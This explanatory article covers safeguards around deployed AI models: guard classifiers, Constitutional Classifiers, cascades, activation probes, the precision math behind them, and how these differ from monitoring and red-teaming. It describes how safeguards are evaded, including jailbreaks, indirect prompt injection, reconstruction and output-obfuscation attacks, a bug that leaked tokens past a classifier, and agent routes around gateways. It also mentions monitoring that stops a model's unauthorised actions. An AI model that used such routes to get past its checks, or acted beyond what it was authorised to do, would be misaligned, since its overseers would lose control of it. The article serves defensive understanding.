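# Protective layers around deployed AI models, compared with monitoring and red-teaming

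## What a protective layer is and how it differs from filters, monitoring and red-teaming

A protective layer is a set of checks around a running AI model that can block, change or reroute a request, an answer or an action before it takes effect. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents (systems in which a model uses software tools to carry out tasks) use these layers mainly to keep people from getting dangerous help, for instance with weapons or breaking into computers, and to keep outsiders from turning an agent against its user. In product literature, these layers are usually called guardrails.

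Developers also train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests, but people find ways around that training. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, attempts to get around the safety training of its Claude models succeeded 86% of the time without other protection. The rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic added a first generation of classifiers, which are separate programs that read the conversation and judge whether it is harmful. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, and Claude refused slightly more harmless questions, an increase of 0.38%.

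### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom asks a chatbot which household products are dangerous to mix. The question is harmless, but it uses most of the same words as harmful questions, so it is a good example to trace through the system.

Every request comes from an account, so the operator (whoever runs the service) can act before anything processes the question. For example, OpenAI recommends that businesses building on its models attach a stable identifier to each user. After a high-confidence policy violation, OpenAI refuses all further requests to the model under that identifier.

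The next point at which a protective layer can act is the prompt itself. IBM's documentation page *AI guardrails to filter content* describes one of the simplest arrangements. If the filter flags the input, the prompt isn't sent to the model and the user is told it was rejected. Blocking a prompt at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But the decision has to be based on the question alone, and someone cleaning a bathroom may type the same words as someone planning a poisoning.

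If the chatbot searches the web, the model reads the pages it retrieves, and the operator can check those too. When the model then computes its answer, its training may lead it to refuse without any outside component. During this computation, an activation probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states) can check for signs of harmful content before any answer exists.

A protective layer can also check the model's answer, but this is awkward because most chatbots display words as the model produces them. A check that runs alongside can cut the answer short, but by then the user has read the beginning. When a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can hold back the answer while it runs additional checks, and it shows none of the text if a check fails. IBM's filter replaces flagged output with a notice that it has removed potentially harmful text.

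If the user had asked an agent to order the cleaning products, there would be one more point for a check, after the model proposes an action and before the action is carried out. The software company Red Hat recommends strict rules here: a list of permitted tools, limits on what the agent may pass to them, and human confirmation for risky steps. A payment takes effect when the agent makes it, so the user can't simply ignore it as they could a bad sentence.

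After an exchange, the operator can review the record of it for as long as the record is kept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, adds two places to monitor, the hardware and the chain of thought (the reasoning some models write out before they answer).

### Refusals inside the model and checks outside it

From the user's side a refusal looks much the same whether the model produced it or a check did. The difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to measure protection. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of defences against jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold), define a guardrail as an additional checkpoint outside the model's own training. For a guardrail that reads prompts, their condition for a successful attack is

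Assess(P) = allow and Judge(R, G) = true,

where P is the prompt, R the model's response, G the attacker's harmful goal, and Judge a test of whether the response meets that goal. Both halves must hold. The guardrail has to let the prompt through, and the model has to comply.

Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the pass-guardrail rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the guardrail, from the attack success rate, which is the share that end in harmful output from the whole system. If the guardrail passes 40 of 100 attacks and the model then refuses 30 of those, the pass-guardrail rate is 40% and the attack success rate is 10%. Publishing only the 10% would credit the guardrail with the model's 30 refusals. This distortion can be extreme. The title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to the share of refusals credited to a guardrail that the guardrail actually produced.

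How much a second defence helps depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the first. If a model fails on 10% of attacks and a guard misses 10%, then 1% get past both when the failures are unrelated, and as much as 10% when the same attacks defeat both. The US standards agency NIST (2025) warns that detection systems may have correlated failures with the models they monitor. That seems likely when the guard is a language model with similar training. The 1% figure is therefore unconfirmed until someone tests the model and guard together.

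The division of work between the model and the outside checks also changes from one release to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves the outside classifiers to handle 8.5% of those requests instead of 41%.

These terms have no settled definitions. Red Hat uses "guardrail" for any control that can block, redact, rewrite, route or require confirmation, including controls on tool use. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) uses it only for content screening and puts access control and monitoring in separate categories. By contrast, a glossary from the trade publication Forkast counts safety training as a guardrail. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the term "safeguards"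 and includes refusal training, input and output filters, and monitors of the model's reasoning. Two suppliers who each claim that their guardrails stop 95% of attacks may therefore be describing very different controls.

### Filters, layers, monitoring and red-teaming compared

A filtering tool takes in text and returns a score or a label. The operator decides separately what to do with that result. In IBM's product, a simple rule withholds the prompt if the filter flags it. Another operator could use the same result to delay the answer, warn the user, or pass the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with queries on some topics to its Claude Fable 5. A protective layer consists of the filter, such rules, and the software that enforces them.

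Runtime monitoring means reviewing live or recent use to detect misuse, usually after the user has the answer. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system so that its owner or the public learns where it is weak.

| | When it acts | What information it has | Can it stop the present request? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering tool | Whenever other software calls it | The one prompt, answer or document it receives | Not alone; it only returns a score or label | Scores harmful material low or harmless material high |
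| Protective layer | Before the model reads a prompt, while it answers, or before an answer or action takes effect | Whatever its components cover, often just the current conversation | Yes | Lets harm through, blocks harmless use, or sits where the traffic does not pass |
| Runtime monitoring | During use or, more often, hours or days later | Records of many conversations, and the history of an account | Usually not; it can lead to limits on later requests | Notices too late or not at all, or buries reviewers in false flags |
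| Red-teaming | Before release and at intervals afterwards | The system as an attacker meets it, sometimes with inside knowledge | No | Misses attacks that a more patient attacker would find; goes out of date |

Operators want monitoring even when they have a good protective layer, because monitoring uses information the layer lacks. If a layer catches 95% of harmful attempts and an attacker makes 14, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one will. A layer that judges each request separately treats the attempt that gets through like any other harmless-looking message, but monitoring can connect it to the dozen or so flags in the account's history.

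Unlike protective layers, filters and monitoring, red-teaming protects nobody until someone acts on the findings. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. A buyer or a regulator can use these figures, but publishing them did not make Grok 4.5 any harder to break. The better results also call for caution because, as NIST points out, evaluations describe a model at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could do.

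In working systems, the categories in the table overlap. OpenAI, for example, classifies requests to its models by risk and can delay or stop the answer to a worrying one, as a protective layer does. It also uses this classification for enforcement based on monitoring. If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually past seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access.

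A component's name is a poor guide to whether it is a protective layer. A more useful test is whether it can reach a verdict before the harm occurs. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes "misalignment monitoring", a set of classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and automatically stop what they catch. Because this system can interrupt an action in progress, it is a protective layer, though OpenAI acknowledges that it can also interrupt legitimate work. The model and the checks around it are also not fully separate. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, so a judgement about the user made outside the model can change what the model refuses.

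### Attacks, errors and thresholds

NIST defines a jailbreak as a prompt-based attack in which the system's primary user tries to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection is a different problem, although many of the same techniques work for both. It exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. Red Hat attributes the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, and nothing in their architecture distinguishes the two.

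Checks for jailbreaks and checks for injected instructions have to look for different things. A jailbreak is meant to produce a harmful answer, which a classifier trained to recognise such answers can detect. An injected instruction to forward an email may contain no objectionable words, and is harmful because the user never asked for it.

A bypass is any harmful request, answer or action that gets through the layer, whether because of a clever attack or because the check missed a plain request. A false positive is a flag on something harmless. Most checks produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. With a lower threshold, the check misses less harmful content but flags more harmless content. Engineers call the pair of error rates at a given threshold the operating point.

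A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because published results for the same task vary widely on both. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a test of a language model acting as judge on a mix of harmless prompts and indirect injections. Across four wordings of its instructions, the judge caught from 11% of injections, with false positives on 1.4% of harmless prompts, to 93%, with false positives on 18.9%. The paper also covers two ready-made detectors. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless traffic but caught only 8% of indirect injections and none of the directly harmful requests. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless traffic, which makes it useless for most purposes.

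Better engineering can improve both rates together, within limits. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. An algorithm can check for a list of banned words, but none can determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever delete a file. When no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem does not show how often errors occur in practice, and a guard for such a policy might still be very good.

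### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It depends on both the check and how common harmful requests are.

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The check raises 95 correct flags and, from the 999,900 harmless exchanges, about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is therefore about 9%, or roughly ten false flags for every correct one, even though its error rates sound excellent.

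*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that try to predict harmful behaviour, gives the general formula. With b for the base rate (the share of exchanges that are harmful), c for the share of harmful exchanges caught and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Keeping the check exactly as it is and varying only the base rate gives this:

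| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% |

The formula also shows that when harmful exchanges are rare, lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising the catch rate. At 100 harmful exchanges per million, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Keeping the catch rate at 95% but cutting the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% increases precision to almost 49%.

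A check with low precision can still be useful. About one in 12 flagged exchanges is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 of all exchanges. A human reviewer or a classifier that uses more compute can work through 1,095 flagged exchanges but could never work through a million. If the system refuses every flagged exchange, however, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones to stop 95 harmful ones. That might be acceptable for preventing help with a biological weapon, but hardly for preventing rude language.

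Such calculations depend on the base rate, which operators seldom know, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when one interaction in a hundred is an attack. The same formula gives about 8% when one in a thousand is. The paper also cautions against estimating the false-positive rate from deliberately difficult test cases, since ordinary traffic may be easier. It suggests concentrating checks on high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of interactions.

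### What a layer can reach

All these rates assume that the check receives the material it is meant to assess. *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested two text-only classifiers, which worked normally on written prompts, on the same kinds of content in image form. They blocked none of 100 harmful inputs and none of 200 harmless ones, because the pixels never reached them. An operator who looked only at the false-positive rate would have missed the failure, since that rate was zero.

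Agents create more ways around a protective layer because they can act through several routes. Toyoda and colleagues list 15, including calls to tools over a network, direct file operations, and programs that keep running after the agent finishes a step. By their analysis, a basic gateway, which is a checkpoint on the traffic between an agent and its outside tools, checks only one of the 15. Five routes bypass every design they consider except one placed in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel-level check covers nearly every route but records little about the content of what passes through. They tested four of the 15 routes on running systems, so much of the analysis rests on reasoning about the designs.

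A protective layer runs as part of the service, on machines that the operator controls. Its largest gap, which better detection would not close, is that it applies only to people who use the model through that service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, can run it on their own hardware without the checks.

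## Classifiers that read prompts, answers and whole exchanges

Many of the checks that operators run are guard classifiers, separate models that read text and score how likely it is to break a stated policy. To make one, developers write the policy, gather examples of text that does and doesn't break it, train a model to tell them apart, and choose the score at which the classifier flags text.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

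Meta's Llama Guard is an early and well-documented example. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a policy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The policy also defines what counts as a violation in each category, and some of these definitions are debatable. For instance, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive answer is a violation if it doesn't point to sources of help.

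Meta's researchers took opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had gathered. A Meta model wrote answers, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's red team labelled each prompt and answer. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and only 89 under self-harm. The researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, which leaves about 22 self-harm prompts, too few to measure performance on that category with any precision.

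They then trained a fairly small language model to begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe" and to list any categories the text breaks. The classifier's score is the probability the model assigns to that first word, and the threshold applies to this score.

Newer guards are trained on far more data, and other models write and label much of it. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open classifiers with nine fixed categories and 1.19 million training examples. The developers had models write prompts for each category, often in pairs with similar wording, such as a request for a cake recipe and a request for something dangerous. Without such pairs, a classifier might learn to treat "how to make" as a bad sign. Models with safety training rarely produce harmful answers, so the developers got those from models without it. Several Qwen models then voted on the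 labels. The results agreed well with a small set of human labels, but any mistake the voting models share goes into the training data as if it were correct.

The mix of training examples also affects how strict the classifier is. When the Qwen developers doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier became more permissive about borderline text. They used this effect to train stricter and looser versions, then labelled the examples on which the two disagreed "controversial". An operator can treat that label as safe or unsafe, and the better choice depends on which definition of harm applies. The developers compared the two settings by F1 score, which combines precision and the catch rate into one number out of 100. On prompts from Aegis, a public test set, their mid-sized classifier scored 90.8 with controversial text counted as unsafe and 76.3 with it counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation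 test set, it scored higher with controversial text counted as safe (80.7) than as unsafe (68.3).

### Supplying the policy when the classifier runs

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer its policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy as an input, along with the content to judge, and return a verdict with their reasoning. A games forum could write rules against discussing cheating and revise them the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies that can be used this way, including a set for services used by teenagers, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

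The division between fixed and adjustable policies is not always clear. *AdaGuard* (2026) places Llama Guard among the tools with a fixed set of categories, but Llama Guard also takes its categories as part of its input. To make it respond to them, Inan and colleagues took some harmful training examples, deleted the category that the text violated, and changed the label to "safe".

That kind of training matters because a classifier can learn to link familiar wording directly to a familiar label. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt may then leave the verdict unchanged. Its developers trained their guard on the same content under many policies, working out the correct label separately for each policy.

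Following a long policy is still hard for guards. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 conversations, each paired with policies at three levels of difficulty. The guard had to name every rule that the conversation broke, usually about six, and no others. At the easiest level, each rule applies independently. The middle level adds exceptions that waive some rules and conditions that tighten others. The hardest level restates the policy using invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it learned in training. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named exactly the right rules.

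| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

At the middle level, gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised for it. Its main difficulty at this level seems to be combining about 29 rules, rather than understanding any one of them. But judging each rule separately takes about 29 runs per conversation.

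A guard that finds five of the six broken rules fails this test even though it would still have flagged the conversation, so these figures are not bypass rates. The test matters more to an operator whose response depends on which rule someone broke. But some of the errors would affect any operator. Even at the easiest level, models often matched keywords without checking the context, and treated a claim the chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed.

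OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version scored 46.3% on the company's own test, which required correct verdicts under several policies at once. Written reasoning also takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total compute to this kind of safety reasoning. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reduces the delay by compressing the reasoning into ten internal steps that the model never writes out. The resulting guard ran about 11 times faster than a model of similar size that reasons in words, and averaged 84.5% accuracy on tests of policy following.

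Supplying the policy as text is the practical choice for rules that change often or have few examples. A dedicated classifier makes more sense for a severe, stable risk that the operator must check for in every conversation.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic took the second route for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The version behind their main results covers chemical weapons. The short list of blocked topics covers obtaining, producing and using the most tightly controlled chemicals. The much longer list of allowed topics includes the properties of household chemicals, so the person cleaning a bathroom should get an answer. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as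 making a fake ID, because this classifier isn't meant to catch them.

Training data based on the allowed list improved detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests because they allow a lower threshold. The developers had to keep false positives below fixed limits, so if questions about bleach scored nearly as high as questions about weapons, they would have to raise the threshold, and more of the weapons questions would fall below it.

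To turn the rules into training data, the developers used a model that had not been trained to refuse requests. It wrote questions on each topic, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. The developers expanded this set by translating the examples, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless text from contractors. This method lets them respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting to collect real attacks.

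The developers trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt and, like Llama Guard, generates its verdict as text. The output classifier reads only the answer and produces a numerical score as the answer grows. Both worked best when built from a model trained only to predict text. Finished assistants were worse starting points, probably because their safety training had taught them a broader definition of harm than the constitution's.

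Finally, the developers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits on false positives. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs.

Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% on a deliberately hard set of attacks. The developers assembled the attacks from known techniques, aimed them at ten questions about chemical weapons, and discarded any that failed even against a model with no refusal training. Some attacks targeted classifiers in general, but nobody adjusted them based on which ones this system blocked, as a determined attacker would.

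The 23.7% rise in computing costs is an estimate based on the price of processing text. In a sample of Claude traffic, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers averaged 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. The estimate assumes that the output classifier checks each answer once, when it is complete.

A separate test gives some idea of what each classifier contributes. It used a sample of prompts from human red-teaming of an earlier and much stricter prototype. About 14% of these attacks succeeded against Claude's safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both input and output classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

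### Judging an answer before it is finished

If the output classifier waited for the end of each answer, users would have to wait too. It therefore produces a new score after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold. But the training labels apply to whole answers, and a harmful answer may begin quite innocently. Sharma and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier to predict, from each partial answer, whether the complete one will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises

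L = λ · L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as a prediction becomes more confidently wrong. L_text measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets how much weight that gets.

Once the system has stopped an answer, later tokens can't change the decision. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the scores would run 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2. The system stops at the third token, and the low fourth score never comes into play. The developers therefore wanted the prediction to follow the highest score so far, but training on that alone was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives any correction. They blended the two instead:

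p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t),

where s_t is the score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Other streaming guards use the same rule, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an example as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. This rule makes false positives more likely in long answers. If every token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false flag, a 607-token answer would have about a 0.6% chance of one. Scores for neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, so the real effect is probably smaller. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard reduces false positives by requiring two flagged tokens in a row.

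Qwen3Guard's developers also labelled their streaming data differently, marking the point in each answer where harm begins. They cut answers off after each token and had several models continue from there. A token counted as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text up to that token unsafe on its own. They added the second condition because models sometimes continue a harmless start with harmful text. In a test on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence, the classifier's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The streaming version's F1 score was on average only about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete answers.

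A classifier can correctly flag an answer after the user has already received harmful text. Sharma and colleagues' system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases the text that a user would have received before the block was already harmful. A test that considered only complete answers would have counted all 117 as successes for the classifier. Errors in the surrounding software can also let text through. When Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its prototype, a programming error let them receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had raised a flag.

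### What separate checks miss

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help plan a surprise party for her sister, and to call it "the dental appointment" in case her sister sees the screen. The chatbot replies: "The dental appointment is at seven on Saturday. Ask everyone to park round the corner." Anyone who reads only the reply would think it was about an ordinary dental appointment, with some odd advice about parking.

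A classifier that reads only answers gives the same answer the same score, whatever the prompt was. If that answer is harmless after one prompt and harmful after another, the classifier will get one of the two cases wrong at any threshold. A classifier that reads only prompts has to score them without the model's answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two classes of attack that got past Anthropic's separate classifiers. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through harmless material, and output obfuscation attacks get the model to disguise its answer. The input classifier was trained on attempts to set up coded communication but didn't catch all of them.

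Such attacks also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the questions have four options, guessing would score about 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

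Losses like these compound over a long task. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Someone who gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the rest would complete 77% of steps. Over ten steps, that person would have about a 7% chance of finishing, compared with about 60% for someone who gets full detail throughout. The model probably exaggerates the effect because it treats steps as independent and allows no second attempts, whereas real people can ask follow-up questions.

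The gap between 32.3% and 49% is a reason not to rely on this loss of quality, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Neither of the two attacks they measured disguised the answer in a way that could be understood only by reading the prompt.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The exchange classifier, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, judges the answer together with the prompt that produced it. It first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. In the party example, it would read the instruction to say "dental appointment". It also makes reconstruction attacks easier to catch, because the model often reassembles the scattered pieces in its answer.

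In 2023, Llama Guard already judged answers in context by reading the user's side of the conversation as well. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well on whole exchanges without new training.

The change did make the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, because a larger model now had to read the answers. That increase applies to the cost of the classifiers, not the whole service. If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, for instance, an exchange classifier would add about 36%.

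When both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as in the older system. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from reading the prompt, because the new system also judged answers with a larger, stronger model than the older output classifier, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so most of the exchange classifier's extra compute goes to exchanges that a classifier using much less could have cleared.

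## Screening cheaply with cascades and activation probes

A cascade avoids most of that waste by running a small check on every exchange and passing only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two exchange classifiers of different sizes. They then replaced the smaller one with an activation probe, which reuses numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The resulting cascade used about a fortieth as much compute as their original exchange classifier.

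### What a cascade costs

Every exchange pays for the first check, and some pay for the second as well. If c1 and c2 are the costs of running each check on an average exchange, and e is the share of exchanges that the first check escalates (passes on to the second), the average cost is

C = c1 + e × c2

In the first cascade, a smaller classifier screened all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to an exchange classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The first classifier had about a third of the second's size and cost. If running the larger classifier costs 1, the cascade's average cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The smaller classifier accounts for 0.333 of that, or 77%, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

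The check meant to save money had become the main expense. Escalating less traffic would hardly have helped, because every exchange would still have incurred the initial cost of 0.333.

| First check | Share escalated | Average cost | First check's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (larger classifier reads everything) | – | 1.000 | – |
| A third of the larger classifier's cost | 10% | 0.433 | 77% |
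| A third of the larger classifier's cost | 5.5% | 0.388 | 86% |
| Nearly free | 10% | 0.100 | About 0% |
| Nearly free | 5.5% | 0.055 | About 0% |

The last row describes the cascade with the probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. By the formula, it uses 7.9 times less compute than the first cascade, and Cunningham and colleagues report a roughly eightfold saving. Reducing the first check's compute to almost nothing would have cut the total by a factor of 4.3 even if 10% of traffic had still escalated.

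The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. They may well be longer, because a check that updates its score after every token has more chances to cross its threshold in a long exchange. If so, screening would take somewhat more compute than the formula predicts.

### Escalating instead of refusing

In the earlier example of a service with 1,000,000 exchanges, 100 of them harmful, a first check that flags 5.5% of exchanges would flag 55,000, of which at least 54,900 are harmless. If every flag led to a refusal, the service would turn away many legitimate users, such as chemistry students. In a cascade, a false flag at the first stage triggers one run of the second classifier, and the user still gets an answer, perhaps after a short delay. Anthropic's finished system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe escalated.

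The first check needs this freedom because the second check receives only the exchanges that the first escalates. Suppose the second check catches 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives. If the first check escalates 99% of harmful exchanges, the cascade catches 94% of them. If it escalates only 80%, the cascade catches 76%, and even a perfect second check would raise that only to 80%.

It therefore makes sense to set the two thresholds by different criteria. Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller classifier in the first cascade to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming, and the larger one to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations when used alone. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in the cascade at about the same rate per attempt as in the single exchange classifier. Screening with the smaller classifier first doesn't seem to have weakened the defense much,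 although the cascade's second stage was also a newer model, which may have made up for some losses.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. The model has to compute these to write its answer, whether or not anything else reads them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

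z_t = w · x_t + b

Here x_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The total, z_t, is called a logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ, converts it to a probability of harm between 0 and 1:

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives about 0.98, and a logit of −4 gives about 0.02.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues studied in most detail reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and versions that read fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer still takes little computation. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If the protected model has 46 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs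 about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. This is why c1 is effectively zero in the cost formula.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so during training the developers average the logit over the last 16 tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens in a history essay each have a logit of −4, and one, the name of a poison, has a logit of 6. That token alone would get a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average logit across all 16 tokens is about −3.4, which corresponds to 3%. The probe's score therefore doesn't rise much unless signs of harm appear over a run of tokens. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones made the probe worse.

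On live traffic, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead:

r_t = α × z_t + (1 − α) × r_(t−1)

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the influence of older tokens fades. For each conversation, the software needs to store only the previous average, whereas a 16-token window would require storing the last 16 scores.

### Learning from labels that cover the whole exchange

Like Anthropic's first output classifier, the probe must score every token although its training labels apply to whole exchanges.

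Suppose two people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One then asks how to store them safely, so that exchange is labelled 0 (harmless). The other asks how to use them on a neighbour, so that exchange is labelled 1 (harmful). Ordinary training penalises the probe for giving the opening question a high score in the first exchange and a low score in the second. If the two cases are equally common, the probe does best by giving the opening a probability of 0.5, which is far too high for such a question.

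Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the tokens unequal weight in the training penalty:

L = Σ v_t · BCE(y, σ(m_t)), summed over t = 16, …, T

v_t = exp(m_t / τ) / Σ exp(m_s / τ), with the sum over s = 16, …, T

The symbols y, T and BCE mean the same as in the output classifier's formula. A softmax turns the probe's scores into the weights v_t, which add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens scored as most harmful. The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. When τ is close to zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when it is very large, all tokens count equally. The developers set τ to 1.

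Suppose a harmful exchange has only two scored positions. The harmless opening has an averaged logit of −4 and the harmful part has one of 4, which is what the developers would want. Without weighting, the opening incurs a penalty of 4.02 and the harmful part only 0.02, so training would push up the opening's score. With the softmax, the opening's weight is about 0.0003 and its penalty shrinks to about 0.001. The probe can therefore keep giving the opening a low score, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one.

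In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If the probe gives one position a logit of 4 and the other −4, nearly all the weight falls on the mistaken 4, and the total penalty is about 4. This suits a check that runs throughout an answer, where a single high score is enough to trigger a flag. Giving more weight to confident predictions of either kind would not work, because it would again penalize the probe heavily for confidently treating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless.

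In tests, the softmax weights and the smoothing each reduced successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also did better than the rule Anthropic used for its first output classifier, which gradually shifted training towards the highest score so far.

### Combining the probe with a separate classifier
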